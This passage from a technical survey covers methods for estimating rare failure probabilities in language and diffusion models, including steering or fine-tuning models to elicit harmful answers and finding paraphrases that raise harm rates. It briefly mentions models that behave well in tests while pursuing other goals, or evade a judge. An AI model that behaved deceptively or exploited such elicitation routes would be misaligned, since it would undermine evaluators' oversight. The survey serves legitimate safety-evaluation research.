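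For each score, they ran ten chains favouring high values and ten favouring low values. Each chain used ten tilt strengths, with 40,000 steps at each strength, for a total of 8 million steps. A step regenerates 50 tokens on average, so the total is about 400 million tokens, compared with 420 million for their 4.2 million ordinary completions.

They discarded the first 10% of each chain's steps at each strength, because those texts may still reflect the starting point. They also applied the Gelman–Rubin test and dropped every sample from a strength that scored 1.1 or more. About 7 million of roughly 8 million completions remained, including 200,000 ordinary samples added to the pool. Discarding the early steps accounted for most of the loss, about 800,000 completions.

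The tilted samples extended the estimated distributions to much lower probabilities than ordinary sampling could reach. In the talk, Dorman and colleagues give probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples and call this a 10⁸-fold improvement. Ordinary sampling would need about 10¹⁴ completions to produce one such text, so the 10⁸ figure describes how small a probability the method can estimate, not how accurate the estimates are.

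To judge accuracy, they resampled whole chains to obtain 96% confidence intervals. In the tails, these intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from ordinary sampling. Many of the rarest score ranges contained no ordinary samples, so the comparison there requires an assumed probability. One version of the comparison uses half the smallest probability observed with ordinary sampling. The other uses the MBAR estimate, which assumes the result being tested.

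Narrow intervals do not rule out errors that all the chains share, so Dorman and colleagues also compared the final estimates with estimates from the first half of each stage. Most changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly as much as the final estimate, which means the earlier value was either near zero or about twice the final one. They conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude. That is plausible where the earlier value was about twice the final one, but where it was near zero, the chains had only just begun to reach the relevant texts. The researchers recommend longer chains over more chains, because adding chains does not remove this error.

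The samples also showed how the model produces text that is hard to read. Many of the highest-scoring completions repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times without a space, which creates one very long word and raises the number of characters per word. The model gave these texts high probabilities once the repetition had begun. Dorman and colleagues propose counting repeated tokens, which takes little computation, to filter out such text before it is complete.

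Their advice on tilt strength is less widely useful. If the most extreme scores are around 10ᵐ, they suggest strengths up to about 10⁻ᵐ. This rule doesn't account for how much the scores vary. In the normal example, it would give a strength between 0.1 and 1, but the best choice is about 5. They do say, though, that the right range depends on the model, prompt and score. In tests on four more prompts with the same strengths, tilting reached no further into one tail of one distribution than ordinary sampling did.

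### A test with known probabilities

Dorman and colleagues could check their estimates only where ordinary samples were plentiful, so they couldn't check those for the rarest events. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with reliable reference probabilities. They estimated how often GPT-2 Small writes a particular token somewhere in a ten-token continuation of a prompt. Their score was the log-probability of the target token, averaged over the ten positions.

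They ran ten chains through strengths 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with 1,219 steps per strength, and added 6,090 ordinary samples, for a total of about 128,000 texts per event. By their accounting, this took 1.38 times as much computation as a complete estimate from their own method, which trains a second model to serve as the proposal.

| Target token | Reference probability | Expected number in 128,000 ordinary samples | Share of chain samples with the token | Estimate from the chains |
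|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 | 1.04 × 10⁻³ | 6.00 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 | 6.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.78 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.44 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The chains never produced any of the three tokens with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. The trained proposal produced each of the five tokens in at least 17% of its samples, and its estimates were within a factor of about 1.5 of the reference values.

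Yang and colleagues attribute the chains' failure to their local moves. Each move rewrites only the end of a text, so the chains may never reach isolated groups of texts that contain the token. But the tilt was also very weak, since the chains produced "mere" only 1.7 times as often as the untilted model, and "atten" 5.8 times as often. Even perfect sampling from such a weakly tilted distribution would probably have missed the two rarest tokens.

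The averaging in the score helps explain this. Suppose one text makes the target token e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable as another text, but only at one of the ten positions. Its average log-probability is higher by just 0.5, so even the strongest tilt, β = 1, favours it by a factor of only 1.65. A tilt of β = 10 would undo the averaging and favour it by a factor of 148. Yang and colleagues used the same strengths for every event without tuning them, so the experiment shows that this set-up fails below 10⁻⁵, but not whether a stronger tilt would also fail.

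Dorman and colleagues score readability, which rises gradually, so a chain can move towards an extreme text through slightly harder ones. Yang and colleagues study tokens, which are either present or absent, and a token's log-probability is only a proxy for its appearance. Yang and colleagues' events can reveal a wrong estimate, which Dorman and colleagues' rarest events cannot, but they do not test the kind of gradual score the chains were designed for. Neither study measures harmful behaviour, though in the talk Dorman and colleagues list a safety score on a larger model as future work.

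### Tilting the input

Markov chains can also search for rare inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024) count a random input as a failure if it makes a given target token the model's most probable next token. In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which carried out the work, says it hopes such estimates could help prevent worst-case behaviour, such as a model that behaves well in tests while pursuing other goals.

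The target probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and each method had a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With this budget, ordinary sampling would find even the most common failure only about 0.66 times on average. To get reference values, Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. A target with probability 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in that many inputs, so its reference value has a relative error of nearly 50%.

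Their score is the target token's logit, the number the model assigns to that token before converting the logits of all tokens into probabilities. They set the strength of the tilt through the temperature, 1/β. The logit is a proxy for whether the model outputs the target token, because another token may have a higher logit.

Wu and Hilton use the score in two importance samplers:

- **Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS)** tilts each position of the input separately. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at that position would raise the target logit on average, then makes the helpful tokens more common. The probability of an input is a product over positions, so its weight is easy to compute exactly.
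- **Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS)** tilts the input as a whole. At each step, it picks a random position and uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, which it accepts or rejects by the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

ITGIS cannot represent interactions between tokens. If the target is likely only when the last two tokens match, no single token makes it more likely on average, so tilting each position separately does little. MHIS can favour the matching pairs, but it has to find them by changing one token at a time.

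MHIS does not draw its replacement tokens from the input distribution, so the probabilities that cancelled in the cut-and-rewrite rule do not cancel here. Its acceptance rule depends on the probability of each input under P and the probability of proposing the reverse change. The probability of the reverse change is computed from the gradient at the new input, so even a rejected proposal requires a full forward and backward pass through the model.

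Wu and Hilton compared the samplers with activation extrapolation, which estimates a probability from the model's internal values (activations) on ordinary inputs, without needing to find a failing input. Their simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit, and extrapolates to the point where the gap closes. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each activation into a part that affects the target logit and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. It can form about 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 activations.

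In transformers with one, two or four layers, importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

### Rejecting poor proposals sooner

In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues reduce the computation that MHIS uses on rejected proposals. Their version first screens each replacement token with a quick gradient-based test, and runs the model only on proposals that pass. In a two-stage scheme like this, the second acceptance probability has to correct for the first test, or the chain will converge to the wrong distribution.

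On the one-layer model, the screening reduced the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy. That would allow about 20% more steps in the same time and lower the standard error by about 9% if the samples were independent. But a saving of that size cannot help a chain that never reaches the rare inputs. On GPT-2, both versions gave estimates far from the true values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low because, with only 2¹⁶ model calls, the chain rarely visited inputs that led to the target token.

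### Scoring an estimate of zero

If a sampler finds no failing input, its estimate is zero, and an average error over many targets has to include that result somehow. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of p to p̂, so the same relative error gives the same loss whether p is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. It penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, with a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero.

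To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton transform every estimate x into axᶜ + b before scoring it. They choose a, b and c for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss, leaving out one target at a time. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that this fit requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The fit can also hide a failure, because a method that returned zero for every target would afterwards receive about the same loss as a constant guess equal to the average true probability.

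Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and needs no such fit. It adds up the cost of every probability t between the truth and the estimate:

loss = ∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the integral finite when p̂ = 0. The exponent α sets the balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates. If ε is negligible, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalises an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low equally. A larger α penalises underestimates more heavily. The average over targets also weights each loss by a power of p, so that the rarest events count about as much as the others.

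The penalty for an estimate of zero depends on ε. With α = 1.5 and ε equal to p/10,000, it is about 66 times the penalty for an estimate ten times too low. It grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the ranking of methods that sometimes return zero can depend on ε.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu found that ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest targets. QLD avoids zeros, but it recombines parts of different activations as if the parts were independent. Its preprocessing removes only the correlations between parts, so extreme values in different parts can still tend to occur together. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, QLD mostly overestimated rare probabilities.

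Their own method applies splitting to the model's final-layer activations. They first fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs and draw a population from it. At each stage, the algorithm discards the activations furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and moves the copies by small random steps. The gradient of the fitted distribution guides these steps and keeps the activations close to typical ones. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions that survive each stage.

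The search does not need to find a failing input or run a backward pass through the whole model. However, it estimates the probability of failure under the fitted distribution. That distribution may include activations that no real input produces, or give too little probability to activations that some inputs do produce, and more samples would not remove any resulting error.

Whether splitting or QLD does better depends on the loss. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about the same on the two-layer model. When the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tended to overestimate.

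The order of two methods can reverse when the loss changes. Suppose one method's estimates are always five times too high and another's are always three times too low. The second has the smaller squared error in the logarithm, 1.2 compared with 2.6, but the first has the smaller Itakura–Saito loss, 0.81 compared with 0.90. Parulekar and Liu therefore recommend choosing the method according to how much harm each kind of error would do. An audit for catastrophic failures might accept QLD's overestimates, while splitting would suit a use where false alarms are a serious problem.

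## Trained and steered models in place of the exact tilt

Markov chains reach the tilted distribution slowly. A model that generated tilted text directly, one token at a time, would give independent samples with known probabilities. In principle such a model exists. Write h(t) for the mean of exp(βS) over everything P might generate after the partial text t. The tilted probability of the next token u is then

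P_β(u | t) = P(u | t) · h(tu) / h(t)

These probabilities add up to 1 because h(t) is the average of h(tu) over the next token u. Multiplying them over a whole text gives P_β exactly, because of the cancellation described earlier for the weights.

In the toy text model, each of 20 tokens is harsh with probability 0.1, and the score counts the harsh ones. Tilting with β = ln 9 raises that probability to 0.5 for every token, whatever came before. Even here, the probability under the ideal proposal Q*, which is P conditioned on failure, depends on the earlier tokens. The first token is harsh with probability 0.505. If the first ten tokens are all mild, the text can only fail if the other ten are all harsh, so the probability rises to 1. Once ten harsh tokens have appeared, it falls back to 0.1.

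For a real language model, the sum over continuations that defines h has too many terms to compute, and estimating it from a few sampled continuations rarely works when almost none of them fail. Practical methods either learn an approximation to h or replace the tilted model with a modified copy of the original.

### Learning the missing factor

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, learn an approximation ĥ, which they call a twist. The algorithm grows many partial texts in parallel. It draws each next token with probability proportional to P(u | t) ĥ(tu) and multiplies the text's weight by

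Σ P(u | t) ĥ(tu) / ĥ(t)

where the sum runs over possible next tokens. If ĥ is exact, this factor is always 1. If it is not, the weights drift apart, and the algorithm resamples the texts from time to time, copying those with large weights and dropping those with small ones. At the end, the true value of exp(βS) replaces ĥ in the weight. Multiplying together the average weights from each round of resampling gives an unbiased estimate of M(β) for any positive ĥ. With the failure indicator in place of exp(βS), the same product estimates p.

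Training raises ĥ on the beginnings of texts from the target distribution and lowers it on beginnings that the current twist favours. Neither group is available directly, so the method reweights texts drawn from the twisted model. If failure is defined as yes or no and none of those texts fails, they provide no training signal.

A graded score gives training some guidance before the first failure is sampled. In *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues train the twist towards progressively higher classifier scores, much as a staged tilt raises β. But learning a twist may not be the best use of the samples. Xun, Johnson and colleagues note in *PosteriorBench* (2026) that Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on exact samples from the target did as well as twist learning or better.

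Resampling can also reduce efficiency. Yang and colleagues tried a version that had no learned twist and instead scored each partial text by sampling 20 continuations of two tokens. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, it was on average 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. Repeated resampling had left copies of only a few high-scoring beginnings. This result is evidence against short look-aheads, but it is little evidence about a well-trained twist.

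### Why an imperfect substitute is enough

As with any proposal, a substitute model Q gives an unbiased estimate if it can produce every failure that P can and the weights are P(x)/Q(x), even if Q does not match the tilt. It is a mistake to use the tilt's own weight, exp(ψ(β) − βS), for samples from a model that only approximates the tilt.

Suppose that in the toy model we train a substitute to produce harsh tokens half the time, but it produces them only 40% of the time. If we used the exact tilt's weights, the estimate would converge to a value 36% below p. If we instead compute the weights from the substitute's own probabilities, each harsh token contributes a factor of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and each mild one a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the estimate converges to p. The relative second moment is then 7.0, compared with 4.7 for the exact tilt, so a 10% error takes about 600 samples instead of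 370.

The estimate can require far more samples when a trained or steered model gives too little probability to some kinds of failure, so experiments are needed to determine whether such models make good proposals.

### A steered model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They took 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, without adding jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from five open-weight models. The table compares these samples with a single answer per request, generated by always taking the most probable next token.

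| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one most-probable answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Their proposal is a copy of the model, which they steer to comply more often by adding an adjustable shift to its internal activations. Two other settings keep the sampling close to the original model. At each token, the sampler mixes the copy's probabilities with the original's, giving the original a share α, so no token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. After a chosen number of tokens, the sampler uses only the original model, so every later token multiplies the weight by exactly 1.

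The handover matters most for long answers. In the earlier example, irrelevant spelling choices multiplied the second moment by about 730 million over 500 tokens. Handing over after 20 tokens would limit the increase to a factor of 2.3.

To choose the three settings, Angell and colleagues generate pilot answers under randomly chosen settings. They then pick the combination that gives the harmful pilot answers the highest average log-probability, weighted to represent the original model. This is the cross-entropy rule from the discussion of tilt strength, applied to a family of steered models, and it requires some harmful answers in the pilot. They tune on a tenth of the requests and use a single proposal for all 313. This saves work, but one strength may not suit prompts with different score distributions.

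With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report an overall saving of 10 to 20 times, and estimates of probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. When they varied the steering strength, the setting chosen by cross-entropy had the smallest squared error on every model.

They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

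The reference values limit these comparisons because each comes from only 10,000 plain samples, which contain one failure on average when the probability is 10⁻⁴. Even at an estimate of 10⁻³, the 95% interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³ (the paper misprints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴). The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, which makes the reference values too high for the rarest failures that remain. A failure with probability 10⁻⁵ turns up in about 10% of reference runs, and each of those runs gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴ or more, so a correct estimate from the steered model would look at least ten times too low.

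The plain samples cannot confirm estimates below 10⁻⁴. One estimate for Phi-4 is 5.0 × 10⁻¹². The true value may be that small, but a proposal that missed the main ways the model fails would also produce a very small estimate.

### From known requests to unseen ones

An estimate for one wording of a request may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain paraphrases of each of the 313 requests, which it did for all but four. Some paraphrases changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19.

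Plain sampling confirmed the differences. For a subset of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to its worst paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

They then used the estimates to predict the risk from requests they had not tested. Let G(τ) be the fraction of requests whose failure probability is at most τ. If n new requests are independent draws from the same population, the chance that at least one has a failure probability above τ is

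1 − G(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one request in a thousand is above τ, a thousand new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one that is. Angell and colleagues estimated G from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, and their predictions were close to the results on the other 70% at several values of τ.

This is a fairly easy test. The description suggests that Angell and colleagues split the paraphrases at random, in which case almost every original request has paraphrases on both sides of the split, whereas real users would ask about new subjects. Because the prediction uses the observed fractions directly, it also assigns zero probability to exceeding the highest probability in the tested set. Extrapolating further would require an assumption about the shape of the tail, which Angell and colleagues avoid making.

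### Training a proposal without examples of failure

A steered proposal needs examples of the behaviour, and tuning it takes some actual failures. Yang and colleagues designed Iterative Unalignment for events too rare to supply either. The method trains a small set of adjustments to the model's weights and uses the adjusted model as the proposal. The training replaces failures with a surrogate score that can be differentiated with respect to the model's weights. When the event is the appearance of a certain token, the surrogate is the log-probability that the proposal gives to that token, averaged over all positions.

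At each of 300 steps, the current proposal generates 128 texts, and training adjusts the weights to increase the average of

S(x) − λ Σ KL(Q(· | t) ∥ P(· | t))

where the sum runs over the partial texts t of x. The penalty compares the whole next-token distributions of the proposal and the original model, so even a text without the event provides information about every token in the vocabulary.

Averaged over texts from the proposal, the penalty equals λ KL(Q∥P), the same divergence, in the same direction, as in the variational principle. For a fixed score and λ, the best possible Q would therefore be the tilt with β = 1/λ. But the method does not converge to a tilt, because each update treats the sampled texts as fixed and changes only the probabilities the model gives to their tokens. An ordinary score of a finished text does not depend on those probabilities, so it would have no effect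 on the update. The surrogate affects the update because it is computed from the proposal's own probabilities.

This gives a different optimum. Suppose texts are ten tokens long, λ = 1, and the next-token distribution can be set freely after each partial text. Maximising the expression above would then raise a target token's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 0.64%, or from 10⁻⁵ to 1.4%. The logarithm depends on proportional increases, so the surrogate makes even very rare tokens common. The disadvantage is that the factor of increase is about 4,600 times larger where the token started at 10⁻⁹ than where it started at 10⁻⁵, whereas the ideal proposal raises the probability of every text in the failure event by the same factor.

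With a weak fixed penalty, the proposals collapsed onto a few ways of producing the event and gave severe underestimates, while a strong one made them produce the event too rarely. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during training, strengthening the penalty when the effective sample size, as a fraction of the number of texts, is below a target and weakening it when the fraction is above. Until a tenth of the texts contain the event, they compute the effective sample size from the weights of all texts and use a target of 0.005. After that, they use only the weights of texts with the event and a target of 0.1.

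As printed, the earlier target has no effect as a lower limit. The effective sample size of 128 texts is at least 1, so the fraction cannot fall below 1/128, or 0.0078. Until the event becomes common, the rule can therefore only weaken the penalty. The later target can strengthen or weaken it but, like every diagnostic based on observed weights, cannot detect large weights missing from the sample.

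Yang and colleagues also tried a penalty that measured the divergence on texts from the original model. Almost none of these texts contained the event, so the penalty did little to keep the proposal even across failures. When they instead penalised only texts with the event, nothing constrained the early updates.

### How much the trained proposals save

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events, with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Most were the appearance of a single token, for which they had precise reference values. Others required three tokens, or a high score from a simple profanity classifier.

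The main measure is the number of samples at which 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling needs about 3/p samples, just enough to see at least one failure in 95% of runs. The last column of the table includes the computation for training the proposal. All rows are for GPT-2 Small, and each single-token row averages over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Proposal samples | Saving in samples | Saving in computation |
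|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, text of 10 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 250,000 times | 1,750 times |
| One token, text of 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 84,000 times | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196 times | 11 times |
| Three common tokens in order | 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 12 times | 0.017 times |

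Training takes most of the computation. For ten-token texts, it took 213 seconds on one GPU, while drawing 349 samples took less than two seconds. The method therefore saves computation only when the event is rare. Among the five events that required three tokens in order, it needed as much computation as direct sampling at a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

The method needed fewer samples than plain sampling for 230 of the 235 single-token cases, and at least 1,000 times fewer for 58% of them. It also did better than plain sampling in 44 of 47 cases with the profanity classifier. For the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of 15 of the truth in 95% of runs.

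But a factor of ten is a loose standard, and the savings shrink as the required accuracy increases. The plotted comparisons stop at a factor of about three, so they do not show how much the method would save at 10% error.

The more flexible proposals, which changed the model's weights, did better than those that only added a single vector to the activations or output scores. On 50-token texts, cross-entropy searches over such vectors gave no measurable saving. But the trained proposals had larger errors on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2, and they did worse on three tokens in any order than in a fixed order because they had to cover every ordering.

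The surrogates in these tests contain a lot of information about the event. To test a worse match, Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained to produce the token "connect" for related events. The error grew when other tokens also counted as the event, and when the event required other tokens in addition to "connect". No single token marks an answer as harmful, and nobody has yet shown that a surrogate for harmfulness would work as well.

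### How closely the samples match real failures

Producing many failures is easier than producing them in their natural proportions, and *PosteriorBench* measures both. Xun and colleagues use the term "behaviour posterior" for the distribution of a model's outputs given that they show a behaviour. This is the same distribution as the ideal proposal Q*.

The experiment used 50 million sampled responses of up to 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of 20 real user prompts, a billion in all. Simple text rules checked for seven behaviours, such as profanity or a Chinese character in the response, so the labels contain no judge error. This produced 21 tasks, in which the probability of the behaviour ranged from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. Each task had 250 genuine examples set aside for scoring.

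The only feedback a method receives is whether each response shows the behaviour. Its sampler must show the behaviour at least 10% of the time, and each response may take at most twice the computation of an ordinary one. The benchmark measures the KL divergence in both directions between the sampler's failures and the original model's. The divergence from the original model's failures to the sampler's is large when the sampler misses some of them, and the reverse divergence is large when the sampler produces failures that the original model would hardly ever write.

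No method was both accurate and efficient. Selecting system prompts written by another model and steering the activations both stopped improving after about 100,000 model calls. The simplest training method samples ordinary responses until it has enough failures, then fine-tunes the model on them. It took about a million calls to match the first two methods. Five training methods from earlier papers, including twist learning, almost never did better with the same number of calls.

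On one profanity task with a probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, a selected prompt gave a KL divergence of 25 nats from the genuine failures. The sampler swore often, but in ways the original model almost never does. A sampler that fails with probability r needs roughly exp(KL)/r samples for an accurate estimate, which is Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample count with the failure rate written separately. The prompted sampler would therefore need at least 7 × 10¹⁰ samples, compared with about 18,000 for plain sampling. Fine-tuning with 3.7 million calls reduced the divergence to 3.1 nats, which lowers exp(KL) to about 22.

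Steering reached the required 10% on 12 of the 21 tasks. It always worked for profanity and Chinese characters and never for mentions of ChatGPT or goblins. Xun and colleagues adapted the method from Angell and colleagues but applied it to quite different behaviours, so its failures are not evidence against Angell and colleagues' estimates for harmful answers. One part of the method, mixing a sampler with the original model and letting the original finish the response, reduced the average divergence in both directions for every method Xun and colleagues combined it with.

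Xun and colleagues also used the samplers to estimate p from 960 samples each. Estimates from selected prompts and mixtures of prompts were off by 3 to 4.5 nats on average, or a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning combined with the original model gave the smallest error, 1.2 nats. Samplers that needed more than 960 samples by the formula above mostly underestimated p.

Even the best of these estimates would have been less accurate than simply counting failures in ordinary responses. A fine-tuning run of about four million calls draws roughly three million ordinary responses to find its training examples. For a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁵, those responses contain about 30 failures, and counting them gives p with an error of about 18%. Training on them can still help someone who wants many more examples of the failure, but it does not improve the estimate at these probabilities. Yang and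 colleagues avoid this problem because their surrogate needs no examples, but *PosteriorBench* does not test their method.

The methods that need no training also had large divergences on two models of about 30 billion parameters. Every method did worse than on the main tasks when responses could run to 2,048 tokens and a language model judged them for more complicated behaviours, partly because divergence accumulates over a longer text.

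### When the judge is wrong

Text rules make no mistakes about what they measure, but most failures of practical interest need a judge. If the judge misses a fraction m of real failures and wrongly flags a fraction f of other outputs, the probability it reports is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

A small false-positive rate f hardly matters when failures are common, but it can dominate the estimate when they are rare. If p is 10⁻⁶ and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, the reported probability is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. Importance sampling then gives a very precise estimate of this inflated probability instead of p. A proposal tuned on the judge's verdicts will also favour the harmless answers that the judge tends to flag.

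Comparing the result with plain sampling does not reveal this error if both use the same judge, as they do in Angell and colleagues' tests. To judge harmful answers, they used a fine-tuned version of a small model, Gemma-2B. For flattery and invented facts, they used the much larger GPT-OSS-120B and counted an answer only if it showed the trait and was coherent. They acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model might behave harmfully in ways a judge does not detect.

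People can correct false alarms by reading the flagged answers and leaving out the harmless ones. They should start with the answers with the largest weights, since a few of those may account for most of the estimate. Missed failures are harder to correct because they are mixed in with the answers the judge passed.

### When token probabilities are unavailable

To compute the weights, the evaluator needs the probability of each sampled failure under both the original model and the proposal. A steered or retrained proposal also requires access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that require only supplying the start of an answer and reading the next-token probabilities. Adding a system prompt gives one such proposal, since the same model can score the finished answer with and without the prompt.

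Those probabilities must match the way the model is sampled in use. Many systems never choose tokens below some probability cutoff. If P includes such a cutoff, an answer containing an excluded token has probability zero and must get weight zero. Small numerical errors can also add up over a long answer. If the computed log-probabilities are off by an average of 0.001 nats per token in the same direction, the weight of a 500-token answer is wrong by a factor of about 1.65.

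Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and many different chains can lead to the same answer. Angell and colleagues' formula for the weight therefore uses the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. An outside evaluator who cannot see the reasoning cannot compute this weight.

Conversations with several turns are easier in this respect. If the same simulated user replies to both models, the probabilities of the user's messages cancel, and only the model's turns contribute to the weight. When token probabilities are unavailable, the weighted ensemble of Liu and colleagues can still be used, although its best version needs the model's internal activations.

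## Tilted diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images, weather maps and vehicle trajectories by removing noise in many small steps. Developers add normally distributed noise of varying strength to real examples and train a network to recover the originals. Many originals could have produced the same noisy input, so the network learns to output their average. Generation starts from pure noise. At each step, the sampler uses the network to estimate the clean sample, moves part of the way towards that estimate, and usually adds a little fresh noise.

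Write x for a noisy sample, σ for the standard deviation of its noise, p_σ for the density of noisy samples at that level, and D(x) for the network's estimate of the clean sample. If the network is accurate, then

∇ ln p_σ(x) = (D(x) − x)/σ²

so each step moves towards more probable samples. (The diffusion literature calls this gradient "the score". Here the score is still S.) Guidance adds a second push at every step, in the direction that increases S, and the finished samples then tend to score higher.

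### Why guidance only approximates the tilt

The exact push follows from adding noise to the tilted distribution. Write x₀ for the finished sample. The density of the noisy tilted samples at x is proportional to the integral of P(x₀) exp(βS(x₀)) times the density of the noise that turns x₀ into x. By Bayes' rule, this equals p_σ(x)h(x), where

h(x) = E[exp(βS(x₀)) | x]

The gradient of the tilted density's logarithm is ∇ ln p_σ(x) + ∇ ln h(x), so the exact correction is the second term. Here h(x) is an average over every finished sample that x might become. It corresponds to the mean over continuations in a language model and is usually just as hard to compute.

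The gradient of βS at the noisy sample x can be far larger than the exact correction. In the normal example, suppose the finished sample is a single standard normal number and its score S is the number itself. Given x, the finished sample has mean x/(1 + σ²) and a variance that does not depend on x, so the exact correction is β/(1 + σ²). The gradient of βS at x is β, which is 101 times too large when σ = 10.

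Khandait and colleagues instead evaluate the score at the denoised estimate D(x), which gives the exact correction in this example but not in general. For a weak tilt, ln h(x) is approximately β times the expected score given x, and *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes guidance by the gradient of this expectation as a substitute for the exact form that takes less computation. The next term in the expansion is β²/2 times the variance of the score given x, which matters when uncertainty about the final score varies between noisy samples.

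*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) gives an example where the shortcut fails. Suppose P is normal with variance 1, the score is minus the squared distance from a target point, and β = 1. The exact tilt moves the mean two-thirds of the way to the target and reduces the variance to 0.33. Guidance based on one random guess at the finished sample moves the mean 8% past the target and reduces the variance to 0.14. In this example, such guidance gives the same push on average as guidance based on the denoised estimate. Averaging exp(βS) over more guesses reduces the error very slowly. For a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, weakening the guidance at high noise by a known formula removes the error.

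Their second example has two well-separated groups of samples, equally common under P. The score is constant within each group, positive in one and negative in the other. The exact tilt favours the better-scoring group by a factor that grows exponentially with β, but the guided sampler still samples both groups equally often because a constant score has zero gradient. A failure indicator has the same problem. In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) replace the indicator with a smooth step and widen the step when the noise leaves more uncertainty about the outcome.

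Some special cases need no approximation. McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, consider data whose coordinates are all −1 or 1, with a score that is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The tilted denoiser then equals the original denoiser evaluated at a shifted and rescaled input. Ordinary training does not include such inputs, so McDonald and Bartlett add them.

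### Finding failures with DiffTilt

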